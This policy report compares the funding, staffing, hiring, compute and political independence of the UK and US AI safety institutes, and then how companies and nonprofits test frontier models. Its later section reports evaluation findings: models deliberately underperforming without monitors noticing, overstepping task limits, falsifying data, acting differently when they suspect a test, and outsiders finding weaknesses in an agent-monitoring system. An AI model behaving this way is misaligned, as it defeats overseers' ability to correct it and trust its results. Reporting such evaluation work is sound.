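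Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican whose bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, told a July hearing that the agency needed "closer to $100 million". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he had proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the exact cost. The Institute for Progress costed CAISI's tasks separately and estimated $84 million a year for all of them, or $26 million for a minimal version.

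Staff numbers are less certain. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and The Star counted roughly 100 employees in total. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026) says AISI grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The lower figures may leave out policy and operations staff. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so CAISI would have about 30 people if AISI had 100.

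### What can CAISI do with $10 million?

The Institute for Progress assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 people for a year and leaves $200,000 before any spending on computing.

A working institute also needs computers and outside experts. The Institute for Progress adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Dividing different budgets in those proportions gives these results:

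| Annual budget | Employees | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $27 million | 59 | $1.8 million |
| $100 million | 220 | $6.8 million |

With 22 employees, CAISI would have about 20 technical staff and two or three support staff. Its computing budget would cover tests through a developer's interface. An attempt at one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so ten attempts on each of five networks would cost $4,250. Testing 20 models a year this way would cost $85,000.

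Staff time would run out sooner. A thorough evaluation might take four people five weeks, including time to check the records for cheating. If the 20 technical staff each worked 44 weeks a year and spent half that time on evaluations, they could do 22 a year. They would need the other half to build new tests, write guidance, negotiate with developers and work with other agencies.

That allows a reasonable set of automated tests in hacking, programming and mathematics, some attacks on AI agents, and chemistry and biology questions that other agencies help write. CAISI can also use private benchmarks through agreements with METR, Scale AI, SecureBio and others, which NIST listed in its March slides.

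CAISI couldn't afford many large studies of people. An 800-person biology trial run like the one in Massachusetts would take about 118,000 hours of participants' time. Paying them an assumed $30 an hour would cost $3.5 million, not including the laboratory.

The staffing estimates may also be too low. The Institute for Progress expects tests to last many years without major updates, but hacking tests have become outdated much faster. In about a year, models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level tasks to passing most of them. CAISI will probably have to keep its test-builders on that work, though the Institute for Progress hoped to move them to other jobs.

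### How does government pay compare?

AISI and CAISI can offer their technical staff similar salaries, and AI companies can offer the most sought-after researchers far more.

| Job | Annual pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| AISI technical programme manager | £85,000 to £135,000 | $113,000 to $180,000 |
| AISI staff below senior leaders | up to £145,000 | up to $195,000 |
| AISI director | £100,000 to £162,500 | $133,000 to $217,000 |
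| Top of the main US federal pay scale, Washington, 2025 | $195,200 | $195,200 |
| Company offers that some AISI staff turned down | multimillion-dollar packages | $2 million or more |

The first and third rows come from two AI Security Institute job advertisements, *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* and *Director AISI*. The Star reported the £145,000 limit and the company offers. Those offers probably include shares and may cover several years, and an ordinary engineer would get much less. Even so, many AISI employees have clearly given up a lot of money.

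AISI can't match such offers. Paying 100 technical staff $2 million each would cost about £150 million a year, more than twice its annual budget. But raising their salaries by £50,000 each would cost less than £6 million with payroll tax, or about 9% of the budget. That might keep researchers who like the work and have a family to house in London, though it wouldn't attract people who mainly want to get rich.

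AISI probably has so many more staff than CAISI because it has the money to employ more people, not because it pays better. Top salaries at the two institutes are very similar.

### Exceptions to the normal rules

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is part of their normal pay but doesn't increase their pension, because the institute bases its 28.97% contribution on the base salary alone.

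AISI got this freedom partly because ministers wanted its predecessor to work fast and with delegated authority. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, describes in *Reflections on AISI* how the institute then gained more freedom by producing results. Officials who saw unusual methods work tended to allow more of them. A new institute can copy AISI's allowance, but it may need a powerful sponsor until it has results of its own.

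CAISI has several ways around the main federal pay scale and hiring process:

- NIST can create senior scientific and technical posts that pay more than the main scale, though US law caps them too, at $225,700 in 2025.
- It can use the excepted service, a category of federal jobs outside the normal competitive hiring rules.
- It has a special authority to hire critical technical experts. A Senate bill would extend this to 2035, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).
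- It can borrow people temporarily from universities, some nonprofits and other federal agencies.

Borrowing staff fits the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress he wanted. But the federal exchange scheme for universities and nonprofits excludes for-profit companies, where many of the best evaluators work. The Institute for Progress considers borrowing staff a stopgap. In March NIST was still asking its outside advisers how to recruit AI researchers faster.

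### What slows hiring?

Applicants for AISI's technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments and attend two to four interviews. They then need a criminal record check and basic security clearance, according to Tech Nation's *Research Director*, a 2025 AISI job advertisement. AISI also strongly preferred candidates eligible for a counter-terrorist check.

Britain's AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for its other jobs must meet civil service nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. In the United States, the ordinary competitive civil service is mostly closed to noncitizens, which excludes many researchers who trained at American universities.

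Higher clearances are a bigger obstacle for AISI's foreign staff. The counter-terrorist check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, which gives regular access to the most sensitive secrets, usually requires at least ten years. An American engineer could start testing models soon after arriving, but would probably leave AISI before qualifying for Developed Vetting.

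Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits money. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining the institute. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Researchers who own shares in a company they will test may have to do the same, and no government salary can make up for missing a gain that large.

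Hiring delays matter more when staff don't stay long. Suppose an institute has 100 technical posts and its employees stay for two years on average. If replacing each one takes eight months, 25 posts will be empty at any time. If it takes four months, only about 14 will be, so the institute will have about 11 more people at work with the same number of posts.

### Who has left, and where did they go?

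AISI has recruited from AI companies, universities and the intelligence services. Irving had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

AISI lost one of its founders early, when Nitarshan Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024 (UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024)). It has since had three directors in about a year. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Oliver Ilott in September 2025 (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ the following summer. Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, took over in August 2026 (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds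 new executives to top team* (2026)).

Irving's departure in 2026 probably did more damage to AISI's research. He left for family reasons and started Resolution, the alignment nonprofit. *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders' announcement, reports that researchers from AISI's alignment team joined him and sets a target of 40 to 80 staff within two years. That team had run the Alignment Project, so its losses may partly explain why AISI expects no similar grant programme in 2026. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on AISI's strategy, also left for a nonprofit, becoming chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation in October.

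None of the leavers whose destinations are known went to an AI company, but an engineer's move to a company usually doesn't attract the attention that a senior departure does. AISI could show whether it is losing staff to the companies it tests by publishing its annual turnover and the number of leavers who join those companies. CAISI should publish the same figures, although a count wouldn't capture cases such as Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as CAISI's head after four days.

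### What can they do with their computing power?

AISI has priority access to public computing facilities that cost more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers the whole programme, which other researchers also use, so it shouldn't be added to AISI's budget. Researchers trained AISI's filtered protein models on one of the machines, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips.

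By a rough calculation, AISI could use 1% of Isambard-AI to train a model with 8 billion parameters on more than a trillion tokens in a month. Training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. If each chip manages 400 trillion operations a second in practice, 1% of Isambard-AI could perform about 5.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a month, which is enough for a model of that size. AISI could use such a model to study how training data affects behaviour, or to compare two training methods.

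If a frontier model takes 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, training it would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nearly nine months, leaving no capacity for other researchers. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, so AISI would need far more computing power than this to build a frontier model from scratch.

| Research | Computing needed | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model through its developer's interface | Little, apart from the price of tokens | Yes, for both institutes |
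| Running and modifying an open-weight model | Some chips for days or weeks | Yes, though the largest models need a lot of memory |
| Training small models to compare methods | Part of a supercomputer for weeks | Yes for AISI, harder for CAISI |
| Training a frontier model | A very large cluster for months | No |

CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers. But if it divided $10 million as the Institute for Progress suggests, it would have less than $1 million a year for computing. It could ask for help through the TRAINS taskforce from the Energy Department's national laboratories, which own some of the world's largest supercomputers.

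Company credits don't close the gap in computing power. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits, but those are for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. Amazon's cloud credits go to Alignment Project grantees. Model credits cover only the use of a company's models, so AISI couldn't train its own with them. If AISI accepted them, the company would also have one more thing it could withdraw after an unwelcome result.

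Institutes cannot buy some of the most useful access to AI models. Irving wrote that AI companies are the easiest place to do research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or complete access to the inner workings of the newest models. AISI's researchers can do similar experiments on open-weight models, but those are several months behind the newest models, and the results may not apply to them.

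Irving once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside companies. After two years at AISI he called that "a bad take", because company teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of approaches. So a shortage of computing power rules out particular experiments but leaves AISI plenty of other research to do.

### Would more money help?

CAISI would benefit most, and the government could help it without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account has about $1.1 billion, and the Institute for Progress says managers can move roughly 70% of it. Giving CAISI the extra $16 million in the president's request would take about 2% of that flexible money. The NIST programmes that lost the money would object, but the sum is small for an agency of that size.

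A jump to $100 million would be harder to use well. On the proportions above, it would pay for about 220 people, so CAISI might have to hire 190 more. AISI took about two years to grow by that much, even with faster hiring and a prime minister's support. Congress would do better to commit to a budget that rises over three years than to provide all the money at once. That commitment would also let recruits know that their jobs were likely to last.

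AISI's need for more money is less urgent, but its own government is creating competitors for its staff. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the October Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI agents that escape their controls. The unit, the Biosecurity Lab and a £70 million centre for finding software flaws will probably try to hire many of the same specialists as AISI. If these bodies bid against one another, part of the new money will go on paying the same people higher salaries.

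Reorganisation also takes up time that a larger budget can't replace. Ministers abolished AISI's parent department in the summer of 2026 and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would cause uncertainty and loss of focus. It noted that an earlier transfer of digital work into the same department had caused problems with senior recruitment. The Cabinet Office could limit the damage by keeping AISI's pay and hiring exceptions.

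Money also cannot shorten the ten years of residence that Developed Vetting usually requires. AISI can work around that rule by having foreign engineers build a test using harmless material and cleared British scientists add the secret questions and mark the answers.

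## How exposed are the institutes to politics?

Ministers set up the institutes and can rename them, move them or stop them publishing without a legislature's approval. AISI's research has changed less than its new name suggests. CAISI has been disrupted more. In 2026 it lost one director after four days and another after three months, had to pause its reports on AI models, and began answering partly to the White House.

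### What the renamings changed

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI, and Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election. Seven months later, Peter Kyle renamed it, saying it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications. The timing suggests a diplomatic motive as well. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

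AISI's remit no longer includes bias or freedom of speech. Universities can study bias in released models without special access, so AISI gave up little work that only an institute could do, though it could have checked models for bias before release. Research on democracy, including the persuasion experiments, continued through the renaming, and AISI described its study of chatbots and voters that September. Alignment research grew, with AISI announcing the Alignment Project five months after the renaming.

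The American institute nearly lost its staff in early 2025, before it was renamed. Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was dismissing federal employees, and most of the institute's staff were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute would do nothing for American companies' competitiveness. The institute escaped the cuts because members of Congress objected, the technology industry generally supported it and its staff had technical skills, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025).

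In May 2025, Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the administration was planning to rename the US institute but leave its duties largely the same. Five days later, Howard Lutnick announced a name that left out "safety". He justified the change by saying that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The institute had published tests of unreleased American models before the change, and afterward it published evaluations of Chinese models.

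The 2026 order renaming AI "super intelligence" seems to have changed only the vocabulary. The White House said the new term better captures the technology's promise and rapid progress, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). That explanation is compatible with Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

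The new term is a problem for a measurement agency because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, while CAISI's draft guidance on "SI-driven uplift" covers help from the AI models people already use. NIST's staff can't easily object, since Trump has called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

### CAISI's leadership and its reports in 2026

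Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot (2026) reposted. A Commerce Department official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Post's unnamed sources said that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment in advance.

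Burns had a conflict of interest in testing models from Anthropic, his former employer, but the department could have kept him out of decisions about the company, and both institutes have often hired from AI companies. The department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

On 5 May CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A few days later it deleted the announcement because the White House said it would conflict with a planned executive order. Gold reported this for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, and also reported that CAISI had been told to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings with other agencies. The announcement still doesn't appear in NIST's list of the centre's updates.

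David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, persuaded him to postpone signing the order, partly by pointing out that leading companies had already agreed to let CAISI test their models (Frazier, 2026, *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*).

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including White House National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal linked the instruction to worries that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

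A dispute over which agencies should do the work explains a pause on every report better than fear of misuse does. Fear of misuse is a good reason to withhold some details, but CAISI could have published a score without the method of attack. The order gave much of the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and some officials thought this would repeat what CAISI already did. According to Gold, some in the administration wanted testing to go through the NSA, while others said that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way.

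On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

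CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, three weeks after the letter. The following Monday the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had presented him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over CAISI as well. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but hadn't by early November.

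In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which passes on a report by The Information. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to a senior Commerce official.

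On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI. In a general statement, it mentioned American leadership in AI, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, and a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

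Critics told the AP they feared that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. But an informal reporting line makes it hard to find out, because there is no written record of who may change a report or whether anyone has.

### Which reports came back?

CAISI has published some work since the pause. NIST's list shows evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and an item on GLM-5.3, all Chinese models, as well as the October guidance on AI incidents and the November draft on uplift studies. The AP's statement that CAISI had stopped publishing its research is too broad. The AP also wrote that Congress began asking in August why publication had stopped.

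CAISI has published no report devoted to an American model since its 2025 refounding, so the pause didn't end an existing series. It may have prevented a new one, because the May agreements gave CAISI early access to models from three more American companies. Outsiders can't tell whether CAISI had any such reports ready, or whether its agreements would have let it publish them.

Budd's letter may have helped. The first reports to reappear were the kind he had praised, but the administration also had its own reasons to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models. No one has publicly said that the pause is over.

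### Ministers, companies and allies

CAISI's pause shows how dependence on ministers can limit an institute. CAISI kept its staff, access and tests, but could no longer tell anyone outside government what it had found.

Dependence on companies is usually harder to see. The plainest example is Anthropic's decision not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI, which AISI could do nothing about. Companies also give the institutes political support. The industry's backing helped the American institute survive in 2025, and OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the June pause. An institute that published a damaging report on OpenAI could therefore lose access to its models and its political support. But companies gain more from a tester that the public trusts, so they have some reason to tolerate criticism.

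The conflict of interest was greater in March 2025, when Axios reported that Musk's company xAI had signed an agreement to work with the American institute. Musk's team was threatening the jobs of people who might test his models. Nothing suggests that he used the threat to influence a test, but the institute would have had no protection if he had tried.

AISI also depends on the American government, as the June export directive and the reported White House hold in September showed. More independence from British ministers wouldn't reduce this dependence. AISI may even need ministers more because of it, since its access resumed after work with the US government that a technical body couldn't easily have done alone.

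Institutes in allied countries can also protect each other's findings. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results together, and if the US government had blocked CAISI's version, AISI could probably have published its own. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so AISI didn't need the US government's goodwill to test it. If AISI published results on an unreleased American model against the White House's wishes, it would risk its future access.

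### What protects an accident investigator?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents. Like AISI and CAISI, it can't order anyone to act on its findings. It also often has to criticise other parts of government, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines. Congress originally attached the board to the Department of Transportation but made it fully independent in a 1974 law, reasoning that an agency can't properly judge a department it belongs to.

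Several rules protect the board's work:

- Five members run it, each with a five-year term. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.
- The law allows the president to remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- The board sends its budget request to Congress at the same time as to the White House, so Congress can see what it asked for before anyone cut it.
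- It can demand records and testimony, and it doesn't need a company's permission to investigate.
- It must report publicly on the accidents it investigates.
- The transport secretary must reply in writing to its recommendations within 90 days.

The board still relies on companies for expertise, since the firm that built an engine usually understands it best. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts but don't take part in the analysis or write the conclusions. Courts can't admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording.

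A fixed term makes a dismissal more conspicuous, but it may not stop a determined president. In May 2025 Trump removed the board's vice-chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

| | NTSB | CAISI now | CAISI under the Senate bill | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Where it sits | Independent agency | NIST, in the Commerce Department | NIST | Cabinet Office |
| Fixed term for leaders | Five years | None | None | None in law |
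| Legal duty to publish findings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Power to demand evidence | Yes | No | No | No |

An AI institute would need protection against officials suppressing its results, because outsiders often don't know that it has tested a model and so can't tell when a result is missing. The NTSB can do without this protection because everybody knows when a plane has crashed, and people would notice if no report followed.

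### Would a law help?

The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, a Senate bill from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell, would put CAISI into law. NIST's director would have to establish the centre within 90 days of the bill's passage and give it 17 functions, including assessing AI systems, supporting red-teaming and working with foreign counterparts. The bill would name it the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation, a name the administration has just dropped.

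The bill would make the centre harder to abolish or to move permanently out of NIST, but it would have prevented little of what happened in 2026. It sets no term for the centre's director, so the White House could still have removed Burns. It contains no requirement to publish test results, so Cairncross could still have paused the reports. It would give NIST no new enforcement powers, so companies could still refuse to take part.

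One provision of the bill might make CAISI more dependent on companies. A company could decide which of the material it volunteers is confidential, and only the company and CAISI could then see that material. NIST's director could still release aggregated information with identifying details removed. A developer might argue that the provision rules out publishing a named model's results if the tests relied on confidential access. Read literally, the provision would also stop CAISI from sharing the underlying material with the NSA and the other agencies it works with on classified threats. Congress could fix this by defining confidential material narrowly and stating that the definition excludes test results.

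AISI has no equivalent bill. In November 2024 Kyle said that legislation would turn it into an arm's-length body, one that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. Ministers have not introduced that legislation and have since moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. A short Act could set out AISI's purpose and require ministers to tell Parliament before changing it. That wouldn't stop a government with a large majority from making the change, but it would force ministers to defend it in public.

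A duty to publish would do more for the public than a founding statute, but it is risky while developers can choose whether to give the institute access to their models. The NTSB can promise to publish because companies can't refuse to be investigated. If CAISI had to publish every result, a developer expecting a bad result might stop sharing its models. A public register of tests would be a safer start. For each new frontier model, the institute would record whether it had access before release, how long it had, and which risks it tested. An official who wanted to withhold a result would have to sign and date a written reason, and the register would still show that the result existed.

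Directors should have fixed terms too, perhaps of four or five years. A fixed term at CAISI would be hard to enforce against a president, as Brown's case shows, but it might persuade good candidates to apply. An AI policy expert close to the administration told Gold that CAISI needs a leader who is technical, politically skilled and well known enough to attract staff. Few such people will leave a better-paid job for one they could lose after four days.

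### The case for staying close to ministers

Distance from political leaders has a drawback, because neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a model's release and their findings matter only if somebody with power acts on them. Some people told the AP that moving CAISI closer to Trump could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. AISI's history supports this view, since a prime minister's backing gave it money, fast hiring and access to companies, all of which an obscure agency would have struggled to get.

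Events in Washington in 2026 also showed how much personal access matters, as companies go to the people they think the president listens to. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

But being in the White House doesn't guarantee influence. Cairncross's office, which Congress created by law in 2021, is inside the White House and has 85 staff. Frazier reports that Bessent nevertheless drove much of the policy on AI and hacking, and that neither man knew in advance that Trump would postpone the May order. Two specialists whom Frazier quotes had warned early on that the office's effectiveness would depend on its director's "proximity to—and the confidence of—the president". An institute that relies on a patron's standing with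 the president will lose its influence when the patron loses that standing.

CAISI's experience doesn't yet support the case for close ties to the White House. White House officials began helping to manage it in April, and since then it has lost two directors and paused its reports. The president's request for the 2027 financial year would nearly triple its funding from Congress. That may be a sign of the benefits that supporters of close ties expect, but Congress has to approve the money.

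Ministers could get good advice without controlling publication. They could choose some of the subjects an institute studies, see its results first and question the staff about them. With a week's notice, they could warn hospitals or banks before a worrying report came out. The institute's director would then publish the report, and any minister who objected would have to record the objection in the register.

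## What can companies, auditors and security agencies do better?

Companies can study their own models in more depth than anyone else, because they have the weights, the training data and records of daily use. Nonprofit evaluators can start work quickly and criticise companies in public, but they need a company's consent to see anything confidential. Security agencies can test a model against real defences, though they publish very little. Six large American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

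### Who tested GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

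Apollo Research and AISI tested Astra too, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents for misbehaviour.

| Tester | Subject | What the test required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks | Records of the company's own work | About half as many serious warnings as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol |
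| OpenAI | Whether Astra can evade monitors when told to | The model's written reasoning and the company's monitors | It sometimes can, and its reasoning reveals less than Sol's |
| Apollo Research | Falsifying data | Access to the model | Astra did it much less often than Sol |
| AISI | Staying within the limits of a task | Access to the model | Astra sometimes overstepped explicit limits, including with simulated attacks on software that others would install |
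| METR and Redwood | OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Three weeks with the monitoring system | Several new vulnerabilities |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. AISI's result is compatible with that, because a model can improve and still overstep. But anyone deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised needs to know how often it still oversteps, and they can't learn that from a comparison with Sol.

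OpenAI itself found one of the most worrying results. When its testers told Astra to do badly on a test deliberately, the model could do so without the monitors noticing. The attack on the internal monitoring system is the clearest example of outsiders finding something OpenAI had missed. OpenAI monitors customers' use of Astra with a system modelled on the internal one, so some of the weaknesses may have affected both.

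Outside testers usually get two or three weeks of access to a model. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed nine outside testers for one developer, including AISI and CAISI. None had more than three weeks of continuous access before release. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Testers may also see a different version from the one the public gets. After AISI broke the safeguards on an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI changed them and said its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final set-up. METR (2026) based its findings about Claude Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and wrote them up on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model.

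### What can only a company see?

OpenAI can observe its models as they are used inside the company, while outsiders have to simulate that setting. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests that simulate how a model might behave if a developer used it for safety research. If the simulation is unconvincing, the model may recognise that it is being tested.

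A company can look inside a model for signs that it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined records of test conversations. In 43% of them, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Someone without this access would see only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can run the experiments needed to measure that effect.

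Companies can also act on a result immediately, whereas AISI and CAISI can only advise. OpenAI, for example, paused internal work with Astra-class models that didn't meet its new safeguards until the teams complied.

Each company decides how to present its results. OpenAI reports that resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Another company could honestly publish the 88% figure for an equally resistant model, which would look much worse than Astra. OpenAI also warns that many scores from its earlier cards aren't directly comparable with the new ones.

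A company may even have reasons to make a model look dangerous. An expert quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* said leading developers had good reasons for raising alarms but "also have economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra is a warning, but it could also attract customers who want a very capable hacking tool.

### What can nonprofits do, and on whose terms?

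Money isn't necessarily the main constraint on a nonprofit evaluator. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August 2026. That is nearly five times CAISI's $15 million for the year, although the commitments may cover several years. But donors can stop giving, much as ministers can cut a government institute's budget.

Companies have given METR access to much more than models about to be released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. A test tied to a release date might not cover such models until months later, if at all.

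METR also criticises the companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

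But companies control the terms, and these vary:

- For its test of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received no payment and Anthropic could edit the published summary. Anthropic gave it ten business days' access, scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff.
- For an October review of another risk assessment, Anthropic could veto publication, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It removed nothing. If it had used the veto, the public might never have known that the review existed.
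- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this could help competitors, but METR could tell readers so.

The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR estimated in the October assessment that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. A few days after the assessment, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed. METR couldn't have overruled Anthropic even if it had disagreed too.

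A nonprofit can sometimes get access to a model when a government can't. METR tested Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic didn't submit to AISI, but only because Anthropic chose to give METR access.

### What could a security agency add?

OpenAI's claim that Astra can break into many well-protected systems is hard for anyone outside government to check. A company or institute can build a well-defended network for a test, but it can't attack a real one without the owner's permission. The NSA could test Astra on American military networks, as it has reportedly done with Mythos, and judge whether hostile hackers already use the methods Astra uses.

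Security agencies are also better placed to respond if somebody steals a model or uses it in an attack. They can trace the intruders, share secret warnings with allies and help the victims. This work produces little research that others can use. If the NSA found that OpenAI had exaggerated or understated Astra's abilities, hospitals and banks would probably never hear about it.

### The September 2026 accord

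On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
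- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

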